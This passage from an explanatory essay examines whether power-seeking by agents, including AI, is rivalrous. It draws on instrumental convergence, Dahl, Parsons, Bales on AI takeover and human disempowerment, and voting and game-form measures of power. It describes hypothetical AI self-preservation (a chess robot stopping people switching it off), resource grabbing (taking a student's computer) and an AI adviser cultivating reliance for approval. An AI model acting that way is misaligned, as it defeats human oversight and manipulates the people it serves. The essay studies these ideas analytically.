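# When One Agent's Power Comes at the Expense of Others

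## The question and the ideas it rests on

Power-seeking is the pursuit of a greater ability to bring about results. People, firms and states seek power, and some researchers expect computer programs that act on goals to do so too. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since about 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to seek power, because power helps with nearly everything. Whether the agent also has a reason to take power away from others is a separate question. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) raised it for artificial agents in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but left it open.

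### Ends and means

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. Someone who saves money to buy a house to raise children in has at least two instrumental goals, the money and the house, and perhaps one final goal, raising children.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case about power in a 2008 talk by imagining a robot that wants only to play chess (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off. More computing helps it play better, so it has a reason to get more computing. A robot that collected stamps would have the same reasons. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

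The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. Filing a tax return serves most people's goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put the idea in terms of reasons and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He didn't list power, but as Tarsney points out, later writers named it as a convergent instrumental goal, and most of Bostrom's candidates fit under it, because an agent must survive to bring anything about and can bring about more if it is rich or well informed.

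The strength of such a reason is usually assessed using expected utility. An outcome is a way things could turn out, and its utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

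Suppose the chess robot has one game to play and assigns utility 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. With its present hardware it wins 60 percent of the time, so its expected utility is 0.60. Wiring in a student's nearby computer would raise its chance of winning to 75 percent if the wiring worked, but there is a 10 percent risk that the wiring fails and the robot can't play at all. Taking the computer therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the robot takes it. If the risk were 25 percent, the figure would drop to 0.5625 and the robot would leave the computer alone. (The break-even risk is 20 percent.) The robot would also leave it alone at the 10 percent risk if it cared a little about the student and added 0.1 to any outcome in which the student keeps the computer, because leaving it would then be worth 0.70. Extra computing power would help the robot win in all three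 cases, but the robot takes the computer only in the first.

The claim that power is useful for most goals is weaker than the claim that most agents will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments for instrumental convergence often slide from the first to the second. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He distinguishes both claims from a third, much stronger one, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

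### What Tarsney asked

Tarsney treats power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are: an agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. Nothing in that definition mentions anybody else. He even has a case, a pizza order among very deferential friends, in which everyone has complete power over the result at once. But when agents want different things and won't defer, he finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent can gain some of it only if another loses some. I can get my outcome only if you can't block it. He asked for a formal account of the circumstances in which disempowering others is itself a convergent instrumental goal. (Disempowerment here means a fall in one agent's power that another agent causes, on purpose or not.)

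The gap was already there in 2012, when Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have reason to acquire unlimited resources. He conceded that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates matters "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Yet he concluded that a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats. That may well be right, but it is a claim about other agents, and an argument that assumes no rivals can't support it.

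### Rivalry, side effect and aim

Talk of gaining power "at others' expense" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

Power at others' expense can mean that one agent's gain is another's loss **by definition**. Suppose Ana and Ben own a firm between them, and controlling it means holding more than half of its 100 votes. If Ana goes from 40 votes to 60, Ben goes from 60 to 40 and loses control, whatever their characters or plans. But whether Ben has lost power depends on what we count as power. If Ana runs the firm well and Ben's dividends double, he has lost control of the firm but can do more with his life than before.

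It can mean that the gain lowers others' power **as a side effect**. A farmer drills a deeper well to water more land, the water table drops, and the neighbour's pump brings up air. Had the aquifer been larger, the neighbour would have noticed nothing and the farmer would have been just as pleased. The chess robot is another example, because Omohundro claims only that such a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts while it gathers resources, though this indifference can still do serious harm.

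Side effects of this kind can occur without any visible transfer. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only talk to a person, where each piece of advice can deepen the person's habit of following it. In the simplest case, the person alone could secure a good result every time, and the worst possible advice would always ruin it. A person who follows advice 20 percent of the time can then guarantee a good result only 80 percent of the time, and one who follows it 70 percent of the time can guarantee it only 30 percent of the time. Oberman proves more generally that what the person can guarantee never rises as reliance increases, provided that the advice can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. The guarantee assumes the worst advice the adviser could give, so a benevolent adviser might still leave the person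 better off in practice. The adviser also needn't want the loss to cause it, because it earns approval each round and building reliance can bring it more approval later. In one worked example, the adviser's best policy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

Measuring a side effect requires a baseline, because a loss is a shortfall from what would otherwise have happened. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares a bystander's empowerment (roughly, how much the bystander's actions determine what happens next) after an assistant's action with what it would have been if the assistant had followed a reference behavior.

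Finally, it can mean that a power-seeker has reason to **aim at** the loss. A shopkeeper might rent the empty premises across the road and keep them shut, only so that no competitor can open there. Omohundro (2013) describes a motive of this sort in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where he writes that an agent that reaches resources early gains the advantage of keeping others from using them. In the same passage he lists ways of getting resources that others already hold, ranging from trade to murder. It's odd to treat these as a single tendency, because a voluntary trade normally leaves both sides with more of what they want. So the fact that others hold something useful doesn't show that an agent has reason to weaken them.

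One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the power-seeker would be worse off if the other party independently regained its lost power. The farmer loses nothing if the neighbour connects to the town's water main, but the shopkeeper's plan fails if the competitor finds another shop on the same street. Ben can't regain his majority independently, because Ana would have to give up hers.

The test also shows how the claims are related. Where power is rivalrous by definition, anyone with a reason to gain it has some reason to bring about another's loss, because they can't gain it any other way. That reason may be too weak to act on, as with the robot and the student's computer. Where the loss is only a side effect, a reason to gain power is not a reason to bring about the loss. An agent can also aim at another's loss without strict rivalry. Even if the street had had enough customers for two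 shops, the shopkeeper would still have preferred to have them all.

### Zero-sum in resources and zero-sum in what people want

People often express the rivalry claim by calling power "zero-sum". The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Each player follows a strategy and receives a payoff. For the theory to work, payoffs have to be utilities, numbers that represent how much each player wants a result, rather than amounts of money, land or votes.

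The standard illustration is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. Alice gets 1 if they match, Bob gets 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0. The payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting ½ from every payoff makes them add up to 0, which turns it into a zero-sum game without changing how to play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. No pair of fixed choices in matching pennies is an equilibrium, because the loser would do better by switching. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, each has an expected payoff of ½ and neither can raise that by changing only their own strategy, so the two coin tosses are an equilibrium.

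Adding up the payoffs is an unreliable test for a constant sum, because the scale of a utility is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The forum post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* multiplies Alice's payoffs by 100, which makes the totals sometimes 100 and sometimes 1 without changing the game. A safer test for two players is to look for a pair of possible results, including results that depend on chance, where both players prefer the same one. If there is such a pair, the game isn't zero-sum on any scale.

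By this test, a transfer of money can fail to be zero-sum even when every pound one person loses goes to the other. Suppose two people have £100 between them, and each values money by its square root, so the first few pounds matter more than the last few. An even split gives each a utility of √50, about 7.1. If they toss a coin for the whole sum, each has an even chance of a utility of √100 = 10 or of 0, so an expected utility of 5. Both prefer the split, even though the total is £100 either way.

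Offices work similarly. An incumbent and a challenger compete for one seat, which each values at 10. If one or both run a smear campaign, each loses 3 in public trust. Their chances of winning are even if both smear or neither does, but a candidate who smears alone wins nine times in ten. The table gives expected payoffs, the incumbent's first.

| | Challenger stays clean | Challenger smears |
| --- | --- | --- |
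| Incumbent stays clean | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| Incumbent smears | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

Exactly one candidate wins the seat in every cell, so the contest is zero-sum in seats, but it is not zero-sum in payoffs because both candidates prefer a clean race to a dirty one. Each candidate does better by smearing, whatever the other does. Mutual smearing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets a payoff of 2 when both could have had 5.

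This matters for the claim about aims because in a two-player game that is zero-sum in utility, whatever hurts the opponent helps you, so you automatically have a reason to aim at the opponent's loss. Someone who shows only that votes or pounds have a fixed total, and then calls the situation "zero-sum", assumes that reason without arguing for it. The election example shows that there may still be a reason to hurt the other side, but it depends on the payoffs, and different payoffs, such as a heavier penalty for smearing, would remove it. A commenter on the post suggested always saying what a situation is zero-sum *in*, and the habit is worth adopting.

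### The order of the checks

Judging a particular case starts with which kind of power is at stake, either the range of results an agent can bring about (power-to) or its ability to get another agent to do what it would not otherwise do (power-over). The next question is what the other agents will do, since an agent can do things among people who defer to it that it could not do among stubborn people. The third is which totals, if any, are fixed, and whether the agents need the same resources, as two farmers on one aquifer do. With those answers, one can ask whether disempowering others would serve most goals or only this agent's, and whether the agent would still gain after counting the risk, the losses from a fight and the trade it gives up. The last step is to look at how real agents behave, because an agent can have a reason to disempower others and not act on it, or do harm with no good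 reason.

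## Which kind of power is meant

Two villages, East and West, build a bridge across the river between them. Before the bridge, East could afford ten public projects a year and West eight. Trade across the bridge lets East afford twenty and West twelve. Did East gain power at West's expense?

Nobody disputes the facts in this case, so whether East gained power at West's expense depends entirely on how power is defined. If power is what a village can get done, it did not, because West can do 50% more than before. If power is being stronger than the neighbour, it did, because East's lead has grown from two projects to eight. If power is the ability to make the other village change its plans, both have gained some, since each can now threaten to close its end of the bridge.

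### Power over someone

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard definition of power-over in *The Concept of Power* (1957): the ability to get another agent to do what it would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who sends drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep right does not, because they would keep right anyway.

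Dahl also proposed a measure of one agent A's power over another agent B, which he called M. It is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 percent, so Dahl's power over Jones in this matter is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

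The formula doesn't measure whether Jones is better or worse off. The threat takes away Jones's option of passing the course without reading the book. But suppose Dahl had instead offered him a glowing reference for reading it, and the offer had also raised the chance that he would read it to 99 percent. Dahl's power over Jones would still be 0.98, and Jones would have gained an option without losing any.

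Power-over is always exercised over someone, but the definition doesn't require that person to have lost power, so two agents can gain power over each other at once. Before the bridge, neither village could influence the other's market day, so M was 0 in both directions. If either village can now threaten to close the bridge, and the threat raises the other's chance of moving its market day from 10 percent to 50 percent, M is 0.4 in both directions.

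Power-over is rivalrous in a narrower setting, when two agents want to control the same act. If two managers give an employee contradictory orders, she can obey only one. Anything that makes her more likely to obey one manager makes her less likely to obey the other.

It's also hard to say what one would add up to get a fixed total of power-over. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought one couldn't say who had more power unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

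### Power to do something

Power-to does not have to be rivalrous. A person who learns to read can bring about a wider range of results without taking anything from their neighbours. But power-to can be rivalrous in some circumstances, as with the two farmers who share an aquifer.

The political theorist Peter Morriss argued that power is basically an ability of this kind. He wrote that it is "never constant-sum", though he admitted that one person can occasionally gain power only when another loses it. James Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, a review of the dispute, objects that someone who looks only at power-to hardly considers how one person's power over others affects what those others can do. Dahl's threat to Jones is a small example, since it took away Jones's ability to bring about a particular result.

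### Power as superiority

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes reduced power to "the excess of the power of one above that of another". He did so, in the passage Read quotes, because people's powers hinder each other. Equal powers cancel out, like two tug-of-war teams of the same strength, and only the surplus has any effect.

Superiority is rivalrous by definition. If East can do a and West can do b, East's superiority is a − b and West's is b − a, which always add up to zero. The bridge raised East's superiority from +2 to +8 and lowered West's from −2 to −8. An agent that wants superiority also has a reason to harm its rival, because wrecking one of West's projects adds as much to East's superiority as building one more of its own.

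But superiority doesn't help East if it just wants a school, rather than something the two villages are fighting over. Hobbes seems to have seen the difference. *Leviathan*, published eleven years later, defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which is plainly power-to. Read thinks Hobbes chose this neutral wording on purpose, to shock readers with what follows when people pursue good things amid scarcity, with no law they can trust. Field (2014) argues instead that Hobbes's concept of political power itself changed between his early and late works. On either reading, one person's power as *Leviathan* defines it is another's loss only if the two are in conflict.

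### The quarrel over a fixed total

The belief that the amount of power is fixed is very old. Read cites Benedict Anderson's finding that in traditional Javanese thought the amount of power in the universe was constant, so power could increase in one place only if it decreased in another. The modern argument began with the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who claimed in *The Power Elite* (1956) that power in the United States was passing to a small and irresponsible class. Another sociologist, Talcott Parsons, replied in 1957 that Mills had a "zero-sum" concept of power and saw it only as a means for one group to get what it wants by stopping another from getting what it wants.

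Parsons thought this was like studying how people divide wealth without asking how they produce it. In 1963 he developed the comparison using banks. Suppose ten people deposit £100 each, and the bank keeps £100 and lends out £900. The depositors can still write cheques on their £1,000 and the borrowers have £900, so people now have £1,900 to spend instead of £1,000. This works as long as the depositors don't all want their money at once. Parsons argued that citizens do something similar when they commit to obeying a government's laws and trust it to use their obedience well. The government can then do things that nobody could do before, and his example was the New Deal.

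Power can also shrink when trust collapses, as credit does in a bank run. Parsons thought McCarthyism had done this to American politics. He treated a fixed total of power as a special case that applies when a political system runs on routine and creates nothing new, just as one person's gain is another's loss in an economy with no net investment. He made the same claim about influence in *The Concept of Influence* (1963), where he compared a bank loan to a person lending their name and reputation to a voluntary association.

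Mills could have been right about America even if Parsons was right about power. Suppose an elite holds 30 units of power and everyone else holds 70, and some years later the elite holds 90 and everyone else 60. The total has grown by half, but most people have lost power. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track national income but can't say how the median household is doing. He adds a case from the historical sociologist Michael Mann, who used Parsons's theory to describe how the first states arose around 3000 BC. Those states created enormous collective power, but Mann guesses that most of their inhabitants were worse off because they could no longer leave. An earlier critique, *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), found Parsons's treatment at least as partisan as the view he wanted to replace.

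Hannah Arendt did not think of power as having a total, whether fixed or variable. Power, she wrote, "springs up between men when they act together and vanishes the moment they disperse". It belongs to the group, so one member can't take another's share. A general who jails a parliament would not acquire its power in this sense, because the people who had it are no longer acting together. Read values her attention to public life but finds the theory hard to apply. Arendt called power and violence opposites, yet her example of power defeating American violence was the Vietnamese guerrillas, who were violent too. Power in her sense is also either present or absent, which makes it hard to ask who has gained some.

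The idea that total power is fixed was more firmly established among scholars of international relations. Robert Gilpin wrote in 1975 that "one state's gain in power is by necessity another's loss". David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), objected that real dealings between states are almost never zero-sum. Enemies at war usually share an interest in not destroying the planet, and even poker players care whether the others will want to play again. Players in a zero-sum game also have nothing to negotiate about, so nobody who saw the Arab–Israeli conflict that way could have predicted, or recommended, the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel. Baldwin also pointed out that, under Dahl's definition, A's power over B and B's power over A can rise together, as they did between the two villages.

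Baldwin is right about the model, but he and Gilpin partly meant different things by power. Gilpin said in the same passage that power is always relative. If power means superiority, one state's gain is another's loss even while both become richer and safer. Because this follows from the definition, facts about shared interests can't refute it, but it also doesn't show that the two states have anything to fight about. Showing that would require a further argument that states need superiority. Realists such as Gilpin do argue this, on the grounds that a state's power now depends on whether it would win a war later. Baldwin answered that what wins a war may be useless or even harmful for other purposes. For example, he remarked that threatening voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a New Haven mayoral election.

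Meanwhile, researchers were coming to use Dahl's definition as if power were zero-sum. To apply it, a researcher has to know what B would otherwise have done. According to Read, Dahl and the political scientists who argued with him assumed that B would have done what B preferred, or what was in B's interest, and they looked for power in conflicts where one side prevailed. A teacher who gets a pupil to learn something useful fits the definition, but a study that looks only at such conflicts would miss her power. Steven Lukes went further in 1974 and defined exercising power over someone as affecting them against their interests, so that every exercise of power had a loser. In 2005 he dropped this definition, accepted that power can affect people's interests for better or worse, and reserved the word "domination" for power at others' expense. Chambers (2006), in *Transforming Power*, likewise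 argues that officials and teachers can use their power over people to empower them.

Read concludes that the zero-sum view can't explain relationships that mix conflict with cooperation, and that most important relationships mix the two. His main example is a democratic election. The parties fight over who governs, but the loser accepts defeat because the rules leave it able to win next time. Both sides have to work to maintain those rules, and someone who counts only the fight as power will take that joint work for granted. Read thinks Parsons and Arendt saw what the zero-sum view misses but built flawed theories around it. He lists what a better theory would need, including an account of which particular people gain or lose when the total amount of power changes, but he doesn't supply the theory.

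### Does AI power mean human disempowerment?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, applies the distinction between power-to and power-over to a common worry. Some people expect AI systems to acquire a great deal of power and conclude that humans will lose theirs. The simplest argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another is disempowered.
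2. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
3. So others will be disempowered, and humans will probably be among them.

Bales says that power has a "dual nature" if the first line is true. He avoids the term "zero-sum" because it also implies that the winner gains the same thing the loser loses, and that gains and losses can be measured in a common unit and add up to zero. A kidnapper gains the power to demand a ransom and the captive loses the power to go home, but it makes little sense to ask whether the two amounts cancel.

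The first line is false for power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and so able to do more, and her patients can do more as well. Bales says that power-over does have a dual nature, but one of his own examples shows that this needs qualifying. A good basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but they consent to this and benefit from it, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. On his account, people are disempowered by illegitimate power over them, which he calls **domination**. Nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, so the first line is true of domination, but only because the definition already includes the loss. Anyone who relies on it must first show that the power is illegitimate.

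The second line rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, a claim about power-to. Omohundro's chess robot would seek computing power to win games, whether or not it has power over anyone. With the senses written in, the argument is that domination disempowers others and AI systems will gain power-to, so humans will be disempowered. This conclusion does not follow. The original looked sound only because "power" changed meaning between the first line and the second, which logicians call equivocation.

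In Bales's view, an AI system with power-to might still use it to get power over people, since their labour could be useful and their interference could be a nuisance. It might also disempower people without controlling them, for instance by taking resources they need. But these are predictions about what AI systems will do, and Bales thinks they depend partly on how far-reaching the systems' goals are and whether force works better than trade.

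"Human disempowerment" can also mean different things. Besides domination, Bales distinguishes **incapacitation**, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and **disenfranchisement**, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. These can occur separately. An AI system that used up the world's farmland would incapacitate people without giving anyone orders. One that hired people at good wages would have power over them but might leave them better able to live as they like. Whether this would be domination is disputed. Bales thinks it would be if the system exercised its power for its own ends, even if the workers benefited. If humans kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live very well but have no say in most of what civilization did. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, though he accepts that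 some would not call it disempowerment at all.

Domination is the only one of the three that requires someone else to hold power. A drought can incapacitate a village, and Bales mentions the possibility that widespread use of AI could make the world too complex for humans to steer, which is different from AI systems seizing control. So evidence that people have lost power doesn't by itself show that anyone has gained it.

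### Three voters and two measures

The effect of a definition of power is easy to calculate in voting. The Banzhaf measure, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, defines a voter's power as the chance that their vote decides the outcome when the others vote by tossing coins. If three people vote yes or no on a proposal, the two others can vote in four equally likely ways: both yes, both no, or one of each in either order.

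When three voters decide by majority rule, a voter is decisive if the other two disagree. That happens in two of the four ways the other two can vote, so each voter has a power of 1/2. If a proposal needs a unanimous yes to pass, a voter is decisive only when both others vote yes, so each has a power of 1/4. If one of the three is a dictator, the dictator has a power of 1 and the other two have 0.

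Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. In their model, voters join the yes side one at a time, and the voter whose arrival makes the proposal pass gets the credit. A voter's power is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which they get the credit. Three voters can arrive in six orders. Under majority rule, the second voter to arrive gets the credit, and each voter is second in two of the six orders, so each has a power of 1/3. Under unanimity, the last voter to arrive gets the credit, which again gives each voter 1/3. A dictator gets the credit in all six orders and so has a power of 1.

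| Rule | Banzhaf measure | Total | Shapley–Shubik index | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Dictator | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Suppose the group switches from unanimity to majority rule. Everybody's power doubles on the Banzhaf measure but stays the same on the Shapley–Shubik index. Whatever the rules, nobody can gain on the Shapley–Shubik index without somebody else losing, because it gives exactly one credit for each order of arrival, so the members' scores add up to 1 in any committee. The index is a sensible choice for asking how the winners might split a fixed prize, but it can't be evidence that power is rivalrous, because its total is fixed by definition. Writers often divide the Banzhaf figures by their total so that they add up to 1 as well. Each member then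 gets 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity, which hides the gain that everyone made.

In a reasonable sense of power, all three voters lose power when they switch from unanimity to majority rule, because they can no longer block a proposal alone. A voter who mainly fears bad proposals would rather keep the veto.

Counting an agent's votes doesn't measure its power either, because power also depends on how the other votes are distributed. *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* (1976) describes three states with three voters, three voters and one voter, where four votes are needed to win. If each state casts all its votes for the side its majority supports, any two states can win together, so each state is decisive half the time. The only resident of the smallest state therefore has a Banzhaf power of 1/2. A voter in a larger state has a power of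 only 1/4, because that voter is decisive within the state half the time, and the state is decisive half the time. If one of the larger states shrinks to a single voter and three votes are needed to win, the remaining large state wins on its own. The resident of the original one-voter state then has no power, despite still having one vote.

### Changing the sense halfway

It is a mistake to prove that power is rivalrous in one sense and then assert that it is rivalrous in another. Suppose West can now afford twelve projects, up from eight, while East's lead over West has grown from two projects to eight. A councillor in West might reason that East has gained power at West's expense, and that West can therefore do less for its people than before. The first claim is true if power means superiority, which is rivalrous, but the second is false because West can afford more projects than before.

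The councillor would be right that West can do less if East used its new money to hire every builder in the district and West finished only six projects as a result. But the evidence would then be about builders, and the size of East's lead alone would not show it. Nor does West's being able to afford more than before mean that it has nothing to fear from East, which may now be able to dictate West's market day by threatening to close the bridge.

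Both errors are easier to spot if one replaces each use of "power" with what it stands for: what West can do, what East can make West do, or how far East is ahead. The first councillor's argument then becomes "East is further ahead, so West can do less", and the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise.

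## What the other agents are assumed to do

Tarsney uses an example to show that power, as he defines it, doesn't have to be rivalrous. Some friends are ordering a pizza to share. They all like mushrooms and green peppers best, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend could get any pizza on the menu, so each has absolute power, the ability to bring about any possible outcome with certainty. A friend who picked a suggestion at random could also bring about any mix of chances, such as a 30 percent chance of ham and a 70 percent chance of anchovies.

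The friends can all have absolute power at once because Tarsney's model contains only one agent who makes choices and treats everything else, including other people, as a chance event with a fixed probability. When we ask what one friend can do, we treat the others' meekness as part of her surroundings, and we treat her meekness the same way when we ask what another friend can do. The definition doesn't cover what would happen if one friend asked for ham and another for anchovies at the same time.

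Tarsney's two conditions for rivalry are that the agents want different things and that they won't defer to each other, and both matter. If the friends were stubborn but still all wanted mushrooms and peppers, none of them could get ham, but none would mind. If they wanted different things but would still defer to each other, each could get any pizza. A friend who wants ham has some reason to want the others unable to stop it only when the friends are stubborn and disagree.

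### One pizza, three assumptions

Suppose Nadia and Tom share a pizza, and each asks for mushrooms, olives or nothing. A topping goes on only if both ask for it. Otherwise the pizza is plain.

| | Tom: mushrooms | Tom: olives | Tom: nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia: mushrooms | mushroom | plain | plain |
| Nadia: olives | plain | olive | plain |
| Nadia: nothing | plain | plain | plain |

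We could assume that Tom keeps the dispositions he actually has. If he asks for whatever Nadia asks for, she can get all three pizzas and has absolute power. If she is just as willing to copy him, he has absolute power too. But Tom's actual dispositions may not help Nadia. If he always asks for olives, she can get an olive pizza or a plain one, but not a mushroom one.

A more cautious approach counts only what Nadia can bring about whatever Tom does, which amounts to assuming that he will do his worst. If she asks for mushrooms, he can ask for olives and ruin the pizza. The only pizza she can be sure of is a plain one, which she gets by asking for nothing. Tom is in the same position. The advantage is that nobody's power depends on anybody's good character, but the standard can be absurdly strict. It implies that a commuter has no power to get to work if the other drivers could block every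 road.

Or we could assume that Tom will do what is best for him, but then we need to know what he wants. Suppose Nadia values a mushroom pizza at 10, an olive pizza at 6 and a plain one at 2, while Tom values olives at 10, mushrooms at 6 and plain at 2. Nadia orders first, and Tom hears her. If she asks for mushrooms, he gets 6 by asking for them too and 2 by refusing, so he asks for them. Nadia can therefore get any of the three pizzas, even though Tom isn't meek and prefers olives. If he valued mushrooms at 0, he would refuse them, and she could get only olives or plain.

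Who orders first matters here. With the original values, if Tom had ordered first, he would have asked for olives, and Nadia would have settled for 6 rather than 2. Whoever orders first can get any pizza, so only one of them can have that choice.

If they order at the same moment, we can't predict what they will get from their preferences alone. Both asking for mushrooms is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both asking for olives. Both asking for nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can improve a plain pizza alone. In another equilibrium, each asks for their own favourite two times in three and for the other's favourite one time in three. They then agree only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of about 4.7, less than either would get by letting the other choose. So anyone who measures power at a Nash equilibrium has to specify which one.

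### Enforcing a result and blocking it

The table of pizzas is what game theorists call a game form. It shows the outcome of each combination of choices but leaves out the payoffs, which would show what each agent wants. *Power in Game Forms* (Miller, 2007) uses such tables to distinguish affirmative power, or **enforcing power**, which is the ability to ensure a particular outcome, from preclusive power, or **blocking power**, which is the ability to prevent it.

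The rows of the table show which of these Nadia has. Her bottom row contains only plain pizzas, so she can enforce a plain pizza and block mushrooms by asking for nothing. No row contains only mushroom pizzas, so she can't enforce mushrooms. Tom's columns show that he has the same powers.

Nadia and Tom can both block mushrooms, and neither's ability to do so limits the other's. But Nadia could enforce mushrooms only if Tom couldn't block them. Miller states that what a group of any size can enforce is limited by what everyone outside it can block. If two groups with no members in common can each enforce an outcome, it must be the same outcome. For example, Nadia and Tom can each enforce a plain pizza.

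If a topping instead went on whenever either diner asked for it, each could enforce mushrooms but neither could keep them off. Each would gain one power and lose another, much as the three voters did when they switched from unanimity to majority rule.

The same distinction applies to voting among states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the rules of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973 as an example. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, for a total of 17. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes to pass. No country could block a proposal alone, because the others always had at least 13 votes. Blocking took 6 votes, so France and Belgium could do it together, and so could Germany and the Netherlands. But when France,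 Germany and Italy voted together, their 12 votes were enough to pass a proposal, and the other three countries could not block it with their 5.

### Why two agents can't force incompatible results

Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced a general way to describe these powers in 1982, for the study of voting in committees. A group is effective for a set of outcomes X if it has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever everyone else does. **Effectivity** is what an agent or group can force. In *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, Pauly (1999) built Coalition Logic, a formal logic for reasoning about effectivity. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* gives this logic a set of axioms from which all its valid statements follow.

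Nadia is effective for the set containing only the plain pizza and for the set containing the plain and mushroom pizzas, but not for the set containing only the mushroom pizza. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who is effective for a set is also effective for every larger set that contains it. An agent can therefore be effective for many sets and still have very little power. An agent that is effective only for the set of all possible outcomes, as each of the six countries was, can't force anything.

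Two agents can't both be able to force results that exclude each other. The proof is short:

1. Suppose Nadia has a strategy that guarantees result X whatever Tom does.
2. Suppose Tom has a strategy that guarantees result Y whatever Nadia does, and that X and Y can't both happen.
3. Each of them chooses independently, so they could use these two strategies on the same occasion.
4. X would then happen, because Nadia's strategy guarantees it against anything Tom might do.
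5. Y would happen too, because Tom's strategy guarantees it against anything Nadia might do.
6. Since X and Y can't both happen, the suppositions in steps 1 and 2 can't both be true.

*Beyond Ability* (2026) derives the same limit for groups from a property called superadditivity. If two groups share no members, and one can force X while the other can force Y, then together they can force an outcome that is in both X and Y. If no outcome is in both, this is impossible, so the two groups can't both have these powers.

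The proof doesn't depend on what Nadia and Tom want. Even if they both loved mushrooms, they couldn't each have the power to force a different pizza. So with effectivity there is a limit on what two agents can do at once even when they agree about everything, whereas the deferential friends in Tarsney's case have no such limit. The two results are consistent because his friends can't force anything. A suggestion of ham works because the others defer, but it would fail against some of the things they are able to do.

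The proof also allows for the case where neither agent can force the result it wants. In matching pennies, Alice wins if the two calls match and Bob wins if they differ. Neither can force a win if they call at the same time, but Bob can force a mismatch if he hears Alice's call first. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) work out in general which sets of outcomes a group can enforce when agents move in a given order and later movers can respond to earlier ones.

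Bob gained that power at Alice's expense, though effectivity over single results doesn't reflect her loss because it covers only certainties. Alice couldn't force a match before and she can't now. But when they called at the same moment, she could toss a coin and guarantee herself an even chance of a match, whatever Bob did. Now she can't guarantee any chance of one. The same proof also limits the chances they can guarantee. If Alice can guarantee a match with probability p and Bob can guarantee a mismatch with probability q, then p + q can't be more than 1, because both guarantees have to hold when they play against each other. These probabilities were ½ and ½ when they called together, and they became 0 and 1 once Bob could listen first.

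Miller finds that as the power relations among groups become stronger, a group can gain power with or without others losing any. Sometimes it becomes able to enforce something that nobody else could block, so nobody else loses the ability to force or block anything. In other cases, it can gain power only because people outside the group lose an ability to block.

### When each controls a separate part

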